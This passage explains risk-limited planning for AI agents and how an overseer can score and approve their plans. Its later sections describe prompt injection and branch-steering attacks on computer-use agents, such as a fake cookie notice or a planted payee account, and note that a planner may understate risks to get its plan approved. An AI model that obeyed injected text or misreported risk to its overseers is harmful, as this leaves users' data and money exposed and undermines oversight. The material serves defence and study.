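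Researchers also disagree about whether RAO*'s plans are optimal. Santana and colleagues describe them as optimal among deterministic plans, but Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, write that the algorithm does not always return optimal solutions and gives no bound on how far they fall short. Khonji and colleagues still see a practical use for such risk limits in driverless cars. If no safe plan meets a passenger's goals, the limits can help locate the source of the risk so that the passenger can change the goals.

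### How planners use up the allowance

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that can drive through either of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and tunnel B has no rocks. Driving over rocks damages the wheels, at a cost of 10, and the limit on expected total cost is 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If it reports rocks in tunnel A, the expected cost of going in is 8, and if it reports none, the expected cost is 2. These average to 5, so a whole-plan limit lets the rover enter tunnel A whatever the sensor reports. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

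One proposed limit applies after every history of actions and observations. At each point, the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost must stay within the original limit. If that limit is 5, a rover with an expected cost so far of 3 may expect at most 2 more, whereas a limit on future costs alone would let it accept another 5 at every step. The rule is less strict than a worst-case limit because a single run can still go over, for example if a tunnel that is probably smooth turns out to be rocky.

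Ho and colleagues compared plans that met only the whole-plan limit with plans from their own algorithm. The tests included two versions of the cave, as well as Tiger, in which an agent listens before choosing a door, and RockSample, in which a rover decides which rocks to examine. The third column gives the share of runs in which a plan with only a whole-plan limit broke one of the later limits. Plans from their algorithm never broke a later limit.

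| Problem | Reward with a whole-plan limit | Runs that broke a later limit | Reward with limits after every history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
| Tiger | −1.69 | 75% | −5.75 |
| RockSample, small | 10.43 | 51% | 6.52 |
| RockSample, medium | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| RockSample, large | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 |
| Larger cave | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |

The later limits reduced the reward by 2% in one RockSample problem and by almost 40% in another. Slow search may explain some of this loss. When Ho and colleagues set the limit too high to matter, their algorithm found a plan worth 14.9 for the medium RockSample problem in five minutes, while a standard solver found one worth 23.9. The simplified cave is small enough to solve exactly, and its result counts against branch limits. The two plans have the same expected cost of 5, so the later limits gave up a sixth of the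 reward without reducing the average damage to the wheels.

A planner can also exploit a whole-plan limit by choosing between actions at random. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) gives an example with three actions, worth 5, 6 and 10 units, which fail with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 5%. Under a fixed limit of 2%, the best single action is the one worth 6. But choosing the 5-unit action with probability 3/4 and the 10-unit action with probability 1/4 keeps the overall risk at 2% and raises the average reward to 6.25. In a quarter of runs, the agent then takes an action already known to carry a 5% risk.

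Such randomisation can greatly increase the expected payoff. In one of Chatterjee and colleagues' tests, in which a robot does risky tasks in a maze, the best randomised plan they found had an expected payoff of 1,166.8, against 645.0 for a deterministic one. The robot learns nothing about the maze from the coin flip, which only uses up the risk allowance. Ho and colleagues prove that randomisation is unnecessary under their rule, because if any plan satisfies the limits after every history, at least one of the best such plans is deterministic.

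Ayton and Williams use their three actions to show that a penalty for failure can't always replace a limit. They let the permitted risk rise with the reward, at 0.4% per unit, which makes the 6-unit action the best one allowed. The 10-unit action scores highest if the penalty is below 125, and the 5-unit action does if it is above 125. The 6-unit action doesn't score highest at any penalty. A defender of expected utility would count this against the limit, because no fixed trade-off between reward and failure justifies choosing the 6-unit action.

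A whole-plan limit also makes checking harder, since the overseer can't judge one branch without knowing how much risk the others have used. Ayton and Williams therefore derive a test for single histories. If F is the combined probability of failure along a history in which nothing goes wrong, the test is

F ÷ (1 − F) ≤ Δ

When every such history passes, the whole plan is certain to meet the limit. If the overseer treats data loss as a chance outcome of the deletion, F is 0.5 in plan D's timeout branch and the score is 1, far above a limit of 1%. The test excludes some plans that meet the whole-plan limit, including this one, but in Ayton and Williams's experiments this reduced the reward by only a few percent on average.

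### Limiting how often the agent ends up at risk

Zhitnikov and Indelman prefer to limit the probability of observation sequences that lead to dangerous belief states. Under their rule, a sequence is safe if, at every step, the agent's belief state assigns a probability of at least δ to being in a safe state. The plan passes if the probability of a safe sequence is at least 1 − ε.

Their example has three equally likely observations, after which the agent is safe with probability 0.1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.7, so the plan meets an ordinary chance constraint that requires 0.7. It fails their rule with δ at 0.7 and ε at zero, because the agent is safe with probability only 0.1 after the first observation. For the disk, suppose δ is 0.99. Plan B passes even if ε is zero, since the data is safe with probability 0.994 after a reported backup. Plan D passes only if ε is at least 1%, the probability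 of a timeout.

An overseer can use the two settings to set separate limits on how dangerous a branch can be and how often the agent can enter a worse one. For a plan with one risky step, the total probability of harm can't exceed ε + (1 − δ). But the rule doesn't limit how dangerous the excepted branches can be. Plan D would get the same result if the data were certain to be lost after every timeout.

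Zhitnikov and Indelman count it as an advantage that their rule does not get stricter as plans get longer. Under an ordinary chance constraint, ten steps that are each 99% safe leave only about a 90% chance of getting through all of them. An overseer often cares most about this overall chance. If each of a hundred steps has an independent 1% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision is 63%, yet a rule applied one step at a time could pass the plan. The overseer can avoid this by having the state record past harm, so that the probability of being safe falls as the chance of an earlier collision rises. In simulations, Zhitnikov and Indelman's algorithms were much faster than the chance-constrained baseline and did equally well on collisions, which is stronger evidence for the rule's speed than for its safety.

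### When looking makes a plan fail

Branch limits can reject a plan because of what the agent learns, even if the agent would have acted the same way without learning it. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing harm. Before taking it, the agent makes an observation that is equally likely to lower the risk to 2% or raise it to 18%, then acts the same way regardless. The whole-plan risk is still 10%, but a 10% limit on every branch now rejects the plan. Similarly, Plan A passes a 10% limit as it stands, but if the agent first ran the original check and ignored the result, the branch risks would be 0.56% and 84%.

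An agent could therefore satisfy a branch limit by not gathering information. Good's theorem about free information depends on the agent being free to ignore what it observes, and a branch limit removes that freedom.

The usual reply is that the limit pushes the agent to use what it learns. If a safe alternative exists, taking it when the risk turns out to be 18% lowers the whole-plan risk from 10% to 1%. An agent that knows the risk is 18% and goes ahead also needs a justification that an agent with no way of knowing does not. This reply is convincing for the disk, because the agent can always leave the data in place at a loss of only 1.

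A limit on every branch fails when all the actions available in a dangerous branch are equally risky. A surgeon may find a complication halfway through an operation, when stopping is as dangerous as continuing. The limit would then reject the plan for a risk that nobody could reduce at that point, and the surgeon could satisfy it only by not looking for complications. When RAMCP can't find a plan within the limit, it chooses the actions with the lowest risk it has found, and it can report that it missed the limit. An overseer could similarly require each branch either to meet the limit or to use the least risky action available, and keep a whole-plan limit to decide whether the operation should start. Plan D would still fail, because keeping the data after a timeout carries no risk of losing it.

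Whether a plan passes a branch limit also depends on what counts as a branch. Suppose the check is rewritten to return "no problem found" both when it finds a backup and when it times out. The agent now sees that message in 90.5% of cases and deletes the data each time, so the risk in that branch is 0.005 ÷ 0.905, or 0.55%. The rewritten plan passes a 1% branch limit, although it deletes exactly the same data as plan D. More detailed observations push branch risks towards 0% or 100%, which makes the limit work more like the worst-case rule. An overseer who uses branch limits should therefore ask what the agent could easily have found out before acting, since the branches written into the plan may not show it.

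### Rankings that reverse

Whole-plan and branch judgements can also conflict even when no risk limit is set. A scoring rule is time-consistent if an expected observation never reverses a ranking of plans made in advance. Average loss and the probability of harm are both time-consistent. A plan's overall probability of harm is a weighted average of its branch probabilities, so a safer choice in one branch always makes the whole plan safer. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) scores robot plans by compounding the probability of failure over each action, and classes this measure as time-consistent.

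CVaR, the average loss in the worst fraction of cases, is different. Suppose an alarm is equally likely to sound or stay silent. If it stays silent, the loss is 0. If it sounds, the agent can shut down and lose 6 for sure, or carry on, with an even chance of losing 0 or 10. The overseer uses CVaR at 50%.

| When the overseer scores the plan | Shut down | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 6 | 5 |
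| After the alarm sounds | 6 | 10 |
| In advance, with nested CVaR | 6 | 10 |

Before the plan runs, carrying on leads to a loss of 10 in a quarter of all cases. The worst half of cases is made up of that quarter and another quarter with no loss, so its average loss is 5. Shutting down loses 6 in every case in its worst half, so the overseer approves carrying on. Once the alarm has sounded, carrying on has an even chance of losing 0 or 10. Every case in its worst half now loses 10, so the overseer would rather shut down, even though the alarm was part of the plan from the start.

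Buchak's risk-weighted rule can produce a reversal in the opposite direction. In Allais's first decision, tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 whichever option a person chooses. Suppose the larger prize has utility 2 and r(p) = p². In advance, the certain $500,000 has a value of 1 and the gamble about 0.99. If the person then learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11, the certain prize still has a value of 1, but the gamble's value rises to (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the person switches to the gamble. Both reversals come from violating the sure-thing principle. Cases in which both plans give the same result affect the choice made in advance, but not the choice made after an observation rules those cases out.

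A nested risk measure avoids reversals by scoring the plan from the end backwards. The overseer calculates the CVaR of each branch, then the CVaR of those scores over the possible observations. If the agent carries on, the alarm branch scores 10 and the silent branch 0, so the worst half of the observations gives a score of 10. Shutting down scores 6, so it ranks as less risky both before and after the alarm. Lowering the score of one branch can never raise the score of the whole plan.

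Nested CVaR also separates the disk plans that ordinary CVaR scored equally. At the 5% level, plan B scores 11.3 and plan D scores 20.8, because plan D's risk is concentrated in one branch. The score therefore no longer depends only on the losses and their probabilities, and it shares the problem that an observation can count against a plan even if the agent ignores it. Suppose the action with a 10% chance of harm has a loss of 100. Its CVaR at 20% is 50, but if the agent first makes the observation that splits the risk into 2% and 18% and then ignores it, the nested score is 90.

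The nested score is hard to explain to anyone who has to approve a plan. Ordinary CVaR at 50% covers the worst half of all cases, but the nested score of 10 covers only the worst half of outcomes within the worst half of observations, or a quarter of all cases. With three such stages at 5%, the score could depend on one case in 8,000, so the same setting covers a different share of cases in plans of different lengths.

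The nested score can also be lower than the ordinary one, so an overseer can't treat it as an upper limit. Suppose one of two equally likely branches has a certain loss of 9, and the other has a 25% chance of losing 10 and otherwise loses nothing. At 50%, the ordinary CVaR is 9.25, because the worst half of all cases includes every loss of 10. The branch scores are 9 and 5, so the nested score is 9.

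### Should an approval bind later?

Decision theorists distinguish several ways an agent can deal with a plan it expects to want to change. A naive agent chooses the plan that looks best now and abandons it when another looks better. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and considers only the plans it would carry through. A resolute agent chooses the best plan in advance and sticks to it, even where it would choose differently if it were starting fresh. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice as rational.

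With ordinary CVaR, a naive agent plans to carry on but shuts down when the alarm sounds. A sophisticated agent foresees this and plans to shut down, while a resolute agent carries on. Suppose the agent must pay 0.5 in advance to keep the option of carrying on. The naive agent pays, since 5.5 is less than 6, and then shuts down anyway if the alarm sounds. Whatever happens, it ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had planned to shut down from the start.

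Ho and colleagues' test on the simplified cave includes a close match for each kind of agent, though they do not use these terms. The rover that kept to its original plan earned 12.00 but broke the later limits in about half its runs. The rover that planned under limits after every history earned 10.00. The rover that planned under a whole-plan limit and replanned at every step earned only 6.12. It first went towards tunnel A for a reward that it later chose not to collect. Replanning lowered the reward in five of the six problems, and in five of the six the agent still broke some later limits.

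An overseer who approves a plan under a whole-plan limit and then reapplies the same limit during the run is in the third rover's position. The plan's early steps may make sense only if the agent is allowed to finish, so stopping it halfway can waste them. RAMCP avoids this with a resolute approach, in which each branch keeps its planned share of the risk. Setting limits after every history avoids it with a sophisticated approach, in which the planner accounts for the later limits from the start.

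The argument for binding approval is that the overseer accepted some danger in one branch for the sake of gains in others, and an agent that can't keep to such a plan can't have those gains. But once the dangerous branch is running, the gains are no longer available. After a timeout, plan D's success in the other 99% of cases doesn't protect the data the agent is about to delete. Averaging is even harder to defend when the branches affect different people. If a medical agent's plan is harmless for 99% of patients and has a 50% chance of injuring the rest, the safety of the majority doesn't compensate the others.

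The commitment in plan D had little merit even before the check. It frees one more disk in a hundred but loses one more data set in two hundred. An overseer who assigns a loss of 1 to a disk that isn't freed and 100 to a lost data set would refuse that exchange both before and after the check. The rover's case is closer because keeping to the plan raises the reward from 10 to 12 with the same expected damage. If many rovers are at work and only the total damage matters, the overseer has a good reason to let the approval stand.

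An approval can bind an overseer only for observations that the plan allowed for. If the agent finds that a backup is unreadable, and the model left out that possibility, even a resolute overseer can reconsider without inconsistency. The plan did allow for a timeout, so an overseer who wants to be able to stop the agent after one should make that a condition of the approval. The planner can then choose the earlier steps accordingly.

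## What if the branch probabilities are wrong or can be manipulated?

Plan B depends heavily on how often the check reports a backup that doesn't exist. If f is the rate of false reports among data sets with no backup, plan B's expected loss is

0.118 + 9.9f

Plan B's expected loss is 0.613 at the assumed rate of 5%. It reaches 1, the loss from leaving the data alone under plan C, at about 8.9%, and rises to about 5.07 at 50%. If someone can forge a positive report every time, the agent always deletes the data, so plan B becomes plan A, with an expected loss of 10.

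The other figures in the model leave more room for error. Plan B would stay ahead of plan C even if the check missed 44% of real backups instead of 2%, or if the chance of no backup were 16% instead of 10%. But errors can add up, and an overseer who varies one figure at a time would miss this. With a false-report rate of 8% and a 12% chance of no backup, plan B's expected loss is about 1.09, although either change alone would leave it below 1.

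Tests can settle some of these doubts. If the overseer tries the check on 33 data sets that have no backup and gets no false reports, f is below 8.9% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only while the check works as it did in the tests, and someone who can forge reports can wait until the tests are over.

### Scoring a plan against a set of probabilities

Suppose the overseer knows only that f is between 2% and 15%. The overseer could calculate each plan's expected loss for every value in that range and use the highest. For plan B, that is 1.60, so the overseer would choose plan C. If the range were 2% to 8%, plan B's highest expected loss would be 0.91, and the overseer would choose plan B. Majumdar and Pavone call this approach distributional robustness. The set of distributions considered can include every one that fits what the overseer does know, such as the average and spread of the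 losses.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler list five conditions on a person's ranking of options. They prove that a ranking meets all five exactly when the person follows this rule, ranking options by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. Under one of the conditions, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options must be at least as good as either. Suppose exactly one of two data sets has a backup, and nobody can say how likely it is to be the first. Deleting either one has an expected loss between 0 and 100. Tossing a fair coin to decide which to delete has an expected loss of 50 whatever the probability, so someone who follows the rule would toss the coin.

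The rule is the same as the average if the set contains a single distribution, and the same as the worst case if it contains every distribution. The theorem doesn't determine how large the set should be. An overseer who raises the upper limit on f from 8.8% to 9% switches from plan B to plan C, so the limit needs as much justification as a single probability would.

CVaR already contains a set of this kind. At the 5% level, no outcome in the set can be more than 20 times as probable as the model implies. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) shows how such a limit works for plans with several steps. An imaginary opponent can raise the probabilities of bad events at each step, as long as the factors it raises them by, multiplied along an execution, don't exceed the limit. The opponent can do the most damage to plan B by raising the chance of no backup from 10% to 100%, a factor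 of 10, and the rate of false reports from 5% to 10%, a factor of 2. It can't also make every report false, because these two factors already multiply to 20. In a one-step example at the 10% level from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the opponent uses its full factor of 10 to raise the chance of one bad transition from 0.1 to 1.

This protects an overseer against a model whose probabilities are wrong by some factor, but it protects poorly against forged reports. If the check's rate of false reports were only 0.1%, plan B's CVaR at 5% would be about 1.2, because even 20 times such a small risk is small. Someone able to forge reports could still raise the expected loss to 10. Outcomes missing from the model are also left out, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor gives zero.

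An overseer can also combine the two precautions. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) defines robust CVaR as the highest CVaR over a set of possible transition probabilities. If f could be anywhere between 5% and 10%, plan B's robust CVaR at the 5% level would be 20.8.

### Faults that stay fixed and faults that change

Robust POMDPs apply the worst-case average to a whole sequence of actions and observations. Each probability in the model can take any value in a set, and planners treat the problem as a game against nature, as Wald did. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) show in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that the score depends on rules of this game that earlier work often left implicit.

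One such rule determines whether nature picks its probabilities once or again at every step. In an example from Bovy and colleagues, a dented blade makes a delivery drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, whereas the effect of the wind keeps changing. If the agent can see the state and the sets of possible probabilities are independent of one another, both versions give the same score. The scores can differ when the state is hidden, because the agent then relies on its memory of earlier observations.

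Suppose the backup check either works perfectly or reports a backup whether or not one exists, and the agent first tries it on a folder that has no backup. If the fault is permanent, the trial reveals it, and the agent leaves the data alone for a loss of 1. If the fault can come and go, the check may pass the trial and then wrongly report a backup for the real data. In that case the trial doesn't help, and the worst expected loss is 10.

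The order of moves also matters. In one of Bovy and colleagues' examples, the agent can guarantee an average reward of 150 if nature must choose first, but only 30 if nature can choose after seeing the agent's action. In the disk example, suppose one of two checks always reports a backup, and nobody knows which. An agent that picks a check at random has an expected loss of about 5.3. If an attacker can see which check the agent picked and then break it, the expected loss is 10. An overseer can therefore give credit for a random choice when the fault already exists, but not when an attacker can see the choice before causing the fault.

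### When an observation makes the agent less certain

When an agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, an event can have a range of probabilities. Dilation occurs when every possible result of an observation would widen this range. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that this conflicts with the familiar result that free information is worth having.

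*When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes a doctor deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. The doctor knows how common each disease is, then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor doesn't know how address and disease are related. Every probability of tuberculosis from 0 to 1 is now consistent with what the doctor knows, whatever the address. Many doctors would ignore the address. Grünwald and Halpern prove that this gives the lowest worst-case expected loss, provided that any relationship between address and disease is possible and that the loss depends only on the treatment and the disease.

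Using the address can make an agent's predictions worse. Suppose an agent has to predict which of two things is true, and one of them has a probability of 1/3. If it ignores an observation like the address, it picks the likelier one and is wrong a third of the time. If it updates the whole set of probabilities on that observation and then minimises its worst-case chance of error, it tosses a coin and is wrong half the time.

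The same thing can happen with the disk. Suppose the chance of no backup is only 0.5%, so deleting the data without a check has an expected loss of 0.5, less than the loss of 1 from leaving it. The agent then runs a check that adds no loss of its own but whose accuracy is completely unknown. Whatever the check reports, the probability of no backup could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst-case expected loss from deletion is then 100, so the agent leaves the data in place and loses 1. By this rule, an overseer who expects this should accept a loss of up to 0.5 to keep the check out of the plan.

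Dilation can make a free check harmful when the agent recalculates the worst case after seeing the result and abandons its original plan. The check isn't harmful in itself, since the plan can still have the agent ignore the result. CVaR can lead to the same kind of reversal, and an overseer can prevent it by approving a fixed response to each result.

Knowing roughly how accurate the check is can also prevent dilation. With the original 10% chance of no backup, suppose the overseer knows that the check reports a nonexistent backup 2% to 8% of the time and misses a real one 1% to 3% of the time. The chance of no backup is then between 0.2% and 0.9% if the check reports one, and between 77% and 92% if it doesn't. Neither range includes the original 10%, so the check is informative even though its exact accuracy is unknown. Advice to check first is therefore sound here, but not when nobody has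 tested the check. Dilation also depends on which rule is used to update the set of distributions. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) argues that choosing a rule means making an assumption about how information came to be missing.

An agent can also start by treating all possible accuracies of the check as equally likely, then learn from experience. At first, it ignores the check. Suppose it then sees one case in which the check correctly reports a backup. The next such report raises the probability of a backup from p = 0.9 to only 0.923, by Grünwald and Halpern's formula, 4p ÷ (p + 3). They also show that an agent that learns this way may make worse decisions after only a few observations than one that ignores the check.

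### When the plan-maker supplies the probabilities

The agent that writes a plan often estimates the plan's branch probabilities too. Suppose the agent puts the rate of false reports at 1%, while the overseer thinks it is 15%. Plan B's expected loss is 0.22 by the agent's figure and 1.60 by the overseer's. The overseer should take the agent's actions as given and calculate the harm with its own probabilities, as it does when it knows more than the agent. An overseer who isn't sure which figure is better can put both in the set, which again gives 1.60.

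A plan-maker trying to get its plan approved has a reason to understate risks. If the limit is a 1% chance of losing the data, plan B passes whenever the stated f is below 10%, whatever the true rate. A language model acting as overseer may be especially easy to mislead, because such models treat stated priors almost as facts.

An honest planner can also produce figures that are too low just by searching for the best plan. Suppose it tries 20 different checks, each with a true false-report rate of 10%, on 20 test cases apiece. There is a 93% chance that at least one check makes no errors. The planner will choose that check and report an error rate of zero, though the true rate is high enough to make plan C better. To correct for this, the overseer needs to know how many alternatives the planner tried, or to run new tests on the one it picked.

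The break-even rate is more useful to the overseer than the plan-maker's estimate, because the overseer can work out that plan B needs a rate below 8.9% and then check whether independent evidence supports a rate that low. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe automated verifiers that use a different prompt or model from the planner, so that they are less likely to repeat its mistakes.

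### Observations written by outsiders

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a software agent reads, and the language model running the agent follows them. Many agents are vulnerable because they choose each action after reading the result of the last one. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a tool result containing an instruction to send the user's entire chat history to a hostile website.

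One defence is for the agent to write its whole plan from the user's request before it reads anything from outside. Text that arrives later can affect the data the agent handles, but it can't add a step to the plan. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes systems that turn the request into a program and store outside text only in the program's variables. These systems had worked only where the agent had a few tools with known effects. The effects of a click on a web page are much harder to know in advance.

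*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A trusted model writes the complete branching plan without seeing the screen. While the plan runs, a second model looks at the screen and answers questions written into the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and each answer selects a branch. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than 4 on an earlier benchmark where agents used a fixed set of tools. About half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run in any given execution. An attacker may be able to trigger these fallbacks, which an overseer might be tempted to skip.

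Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering. In one version, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The agent's plan includes a step to close such notices, so the agent clicks the fake one and lands on the attacker's website while still following its plan. Neither of the two defences they tested was reliable. One compared the screenshot with the page's code, but attackers could make the code misleading too. The other added a check by an independent model, but small changes to an advertisement's pixels defeated it.

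Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks work in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. Out of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an agent that chose its actions step by step, and 65 succeeded against Foerster and colleagues' system, which uses a fixed branching plan. Fixing the plan therefore gave almost no protection against these attacks, but it blocked all 51 attacks taken from another benchmark, OS-Harm, which tried to add new actions.

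Some attacks don't change the branch. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows exactly the steps the user intended but pays a bank account the attacker supplied. In Zingrillo and colleagues' tests, attacks that changed only a value in an otherwise correct request succeeded 96% of the time against both agents. A fixed plan limits outsiders to choosing among approved branches only if the overseer counts "pay the account shown on the page" as a separate branch for each account that could appear there.

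Zingrillo and colleagues' own system, COBRA, limits in advance what each branch may do, including which sites it may contact and which values it may send. It blocked all 199 attacks in the full benchmark, and 174 of them succeeded when the researchers switched off the protection that each attack was designed to test. The limits have to be specific. In another test, restricting an agent to approved sites stopped none of the 14 attacks that misused an approved site. One attack turned a request to comment on a software project into a request to add an access key. All 14 failed when the limits also specified which operations were allowed.

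Agents complete fewer tasks when they plan without seeing the screen. Given up to five attempts at each of 361 computer tasks, the model Sonnet-5 completed 51% when it could react to each screen and 39% when it ran both parts of COBRA.

### Worst case for what outsiders control, average for the rest

If outsiders can choose the branch, the overseer has no reliable branch probabilities to average over. A mixed rule takes the maximum over observations that an adversary can set and the average over everything else. Let V(n, b) be the expected loss from point n in the plan with belief state b. For an observation that an outsider can set,

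V(n, b) = maxₒ V(next(n, o), b)

and for any other observation,

V(n, b) = Σₒ P(o | b) V(next(n, o), bₒ)

As before, bₒ is the belief state after observation o. The rule has precedents in planning theory. *Planning under Risk and Knightian Uncertainty* (Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros) treats planning with known probabilities and planning with no probabilities as two ends of a continuum. *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (2026) uses a model in which a set of possible next states is drawn at random and an adversary picks one state from the set.

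The first formula leaves the belief state unchanged because a forged observation is no evidence about the hidden state. In plan B, deletion has an expected loss of 0.564 after a genuine report of a backup. After a forged report, the chance of no backup is still 10%, and deletion has an expected loss of 10. An overseer who applied Bayes' rule first and then took the worse of the plan's two branches would give the plan a score of 1, seriously underestimating the danger. An attacker who also knows whether a backup exists can block deletion when there is one and trigger deletion when there isn't, which raises the expected loss to 10.9.

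To test the rule further, suppose that under plan E the agent waits for an outside message asking it to free space. If the message comes, the agent follows plan B, using a check that no outsider can influence. Otherwise it leaves the data alone.

| Plan | What an outsider can set | Average if nobody interferes | Mixed rule | Full worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Nothing | 0.613 | 0.613 | 100 |
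| B | The check's result | 0.613 | 10 | 100 |
| C | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | The message | Between 0.613 and 1 | 1 | 100 |

An overseer using the mixed rule rejects plan B if outsiders can forge the check's result and otherwise prefers it to plan C. An overseer using the average approves plan B in both cases, while one using the full worst case rejects it in both. Plan E ties with plan C under the mixed rule. The overseer can approve plan E without estimating how often the message will arrive, because the plan's expected loss is at most 1 either way.

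One objection is that the rule treats every possible attack as certain. If attackers forge the check's result in a fraction a of runs, plan B's expected loss is 0.613 + 9.387a, which is below 1 as long as a is under about 4%. An overseer who believes that attacks are rarer than that could reasonably approve the plan. But unlike a disk's failure rate, the frequency of attacks can rise once an attacker finds a way to trigger a harmful branch, because the attacker can then use it on every agent with a similar plan. A low rate before approval is therefore weak evidence of a low rate afterwards. Relying on expected loss is easier to defend for an agent that runs once on a private network than for one that thousands of people use on the open web.

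The mixed rule would also forbid many useful tasks if the overseer could only accept or reject a plan. An agent that pays invoices has to act on documents written by outsiders, and the worst branch of its plan may empty the account. Limits on each branch make such plans acceptable by reducing the damage in the worst branch. If the agent can pay only suppliers on the user's own list, and no more than $500 in total, the worst branch loses $500. The limit must cover the total because COBRA, for example, doesn't limit how many times the agent can repeat a permitted operation.

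Such limits don't help with plan B, where the permitted action is itself harmful. A limit can stop the agent from deleting the wrong folder, but it can't establish that a backup exists. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA doesn't verify branch conditions. Its planner is supposed to ask the user when permission for an action depends on something that only an untrusted source can confirm. In 11 tasks with a missing value, such as a delivery address, the agent asked for it every time. When a simulated user supplied the value and there was no attack, the agent completed 10 of the 11 tasks. When the user told it to rely on the record on file, it completed none. No attack succeeded in either case.

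The rule also requires the overseer to know which observations outsiders can set. One attacker can change the results of two checks that read the same web page, even though the checks may look independent. Outsiders may also influence the plan before it is fixed. A planner may read descriptions of its tools, and *SPA* warns that a malicious description can bias it towards a compromised tool. However, assuming that an outsider can set every exposed observation at once may be too cautious. Foerster and colleagues note that attacks get harder as the attacker has to falsify more observations in a coordinated way. An overseer could therefore assume that the attacker can falsify at most k observations in a run, and see how the score changes as k rises. If one forged observation is enough to cause the worst loss, as in plan B, the plan needs a second source of evidence that the same attacker can't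 reach.

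## How much computation does an exact answer take?

Plan B has only four executions, so an overseer can score it by hand. This soon becomes impossible for longer plans. An agent that checks thirty data sets in turn and gets a yes-or-no report on each could see more than a billion sequences of reports. But a plan with many executions can still be easy to score if there is a shortcut. Forty agents that each follow plan B, with independent backups and checks, have about 10²⁴ combined executions, yet the chance that at least one of them loses its data is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. Complexity theory studies when such shortcuts exist for every problem of a given kind.

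### Complexity classes

A complexity class groups problems by how quickly the time or memory they need grows with the length of the input. Here the input is a description of the world, a plan and sometimes a limit on risk. The results below use these classes:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
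- In NP, every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In coNP, every "no" answer does.
- PP contains the problems that a coin-flipping program can answer in polynomial time if it only has to be right more than half the time. Its advantage over a blind guess may be minute.
- The polynomial hierarchy covers questions that alternate a fixed number of times between "for every" and "there is". Its second level includes questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that...?"
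- PSPACE allows unlimited time but only a polynomial amount of memory.
- EXP allows exponential time, EXPSPACE exponential memory, and 2-EXP doubly exponential time, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* notes that EXP-complete problems are provably intractable. The smaller classes might all equal P, though few researchers expect this.

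The computation an exact answer takes depends as much on the form of the input as on the question. A flat description lists every state, while a compact one lists facts that may be true or false and rules for how each action changes them. Forty such facts give about a trillion states, so a compact description can be exponentially shorter than a flat one. The table gives the main results.

| Question | Plan | World description | Complexity | Source |
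|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the plan succeed with more than a given probability? | With or without loops | Flat | In P | *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* |
| Does every execution succeed? | No loops | Compact, without probabilities | In coNP | Lang and Zanuttini |
| Does the plan succeed with at least a given probability? | No loops | Compact, with probabilities | PP-complete | Goldsmith and colleagues |
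| The same | With loops | Compact, with probabilities | PSPACE-complete | Goldsmith and colleagues |
| Does every execution succeed? | Knowledge-based program, no loops | Compact, without probabilities | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Lang and Zanuttini |
| The same | Knowledge-based program with loops | Compact, without probabilities | EXPSPACE-complete | Lang and Zanuttini |
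| Does any plan surely succeed? | Any size | Compact, partly observable | 2-EXP-complete | Rintanen |

Goldsmith and colleagues assume the plan is not much longer than the description of the world. They also assume in their proofs that the agent can see the state, but their results hold without this assumption because a written plan specifies how the agent responds to what it observes.

### Checking a plan without loops

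One failing execution is enough to show that a loop-free plan can fail, and anyone can check that execution step by step. The question "does every execution succeed?" is therefore in coNP. A plan whose executions all succeed may have no equally short proof that they do.

A probability is harder to check because a single execution gives little information about it. Goldsmith and colleagues prove this using majority satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for more than half of the possible true-or-false assignments to its variables. The formula "x or y", for example, is true for three of the four assignments. Counting is easy with two variables, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments.

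Any Boolean formula with n variables can be turned into a planning problem with one action, which the plan takes twice. The first time, the action picks one of the 2ⁿ assignments of true or false to the variables at random. The second time, it leads to the goal if that assignment satisfies the formula and to a dead end otherwise. The plan's probability of success is therefore the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether that probability is above one half is thus at least as hard as majority satisfiability, which is PP-complete.

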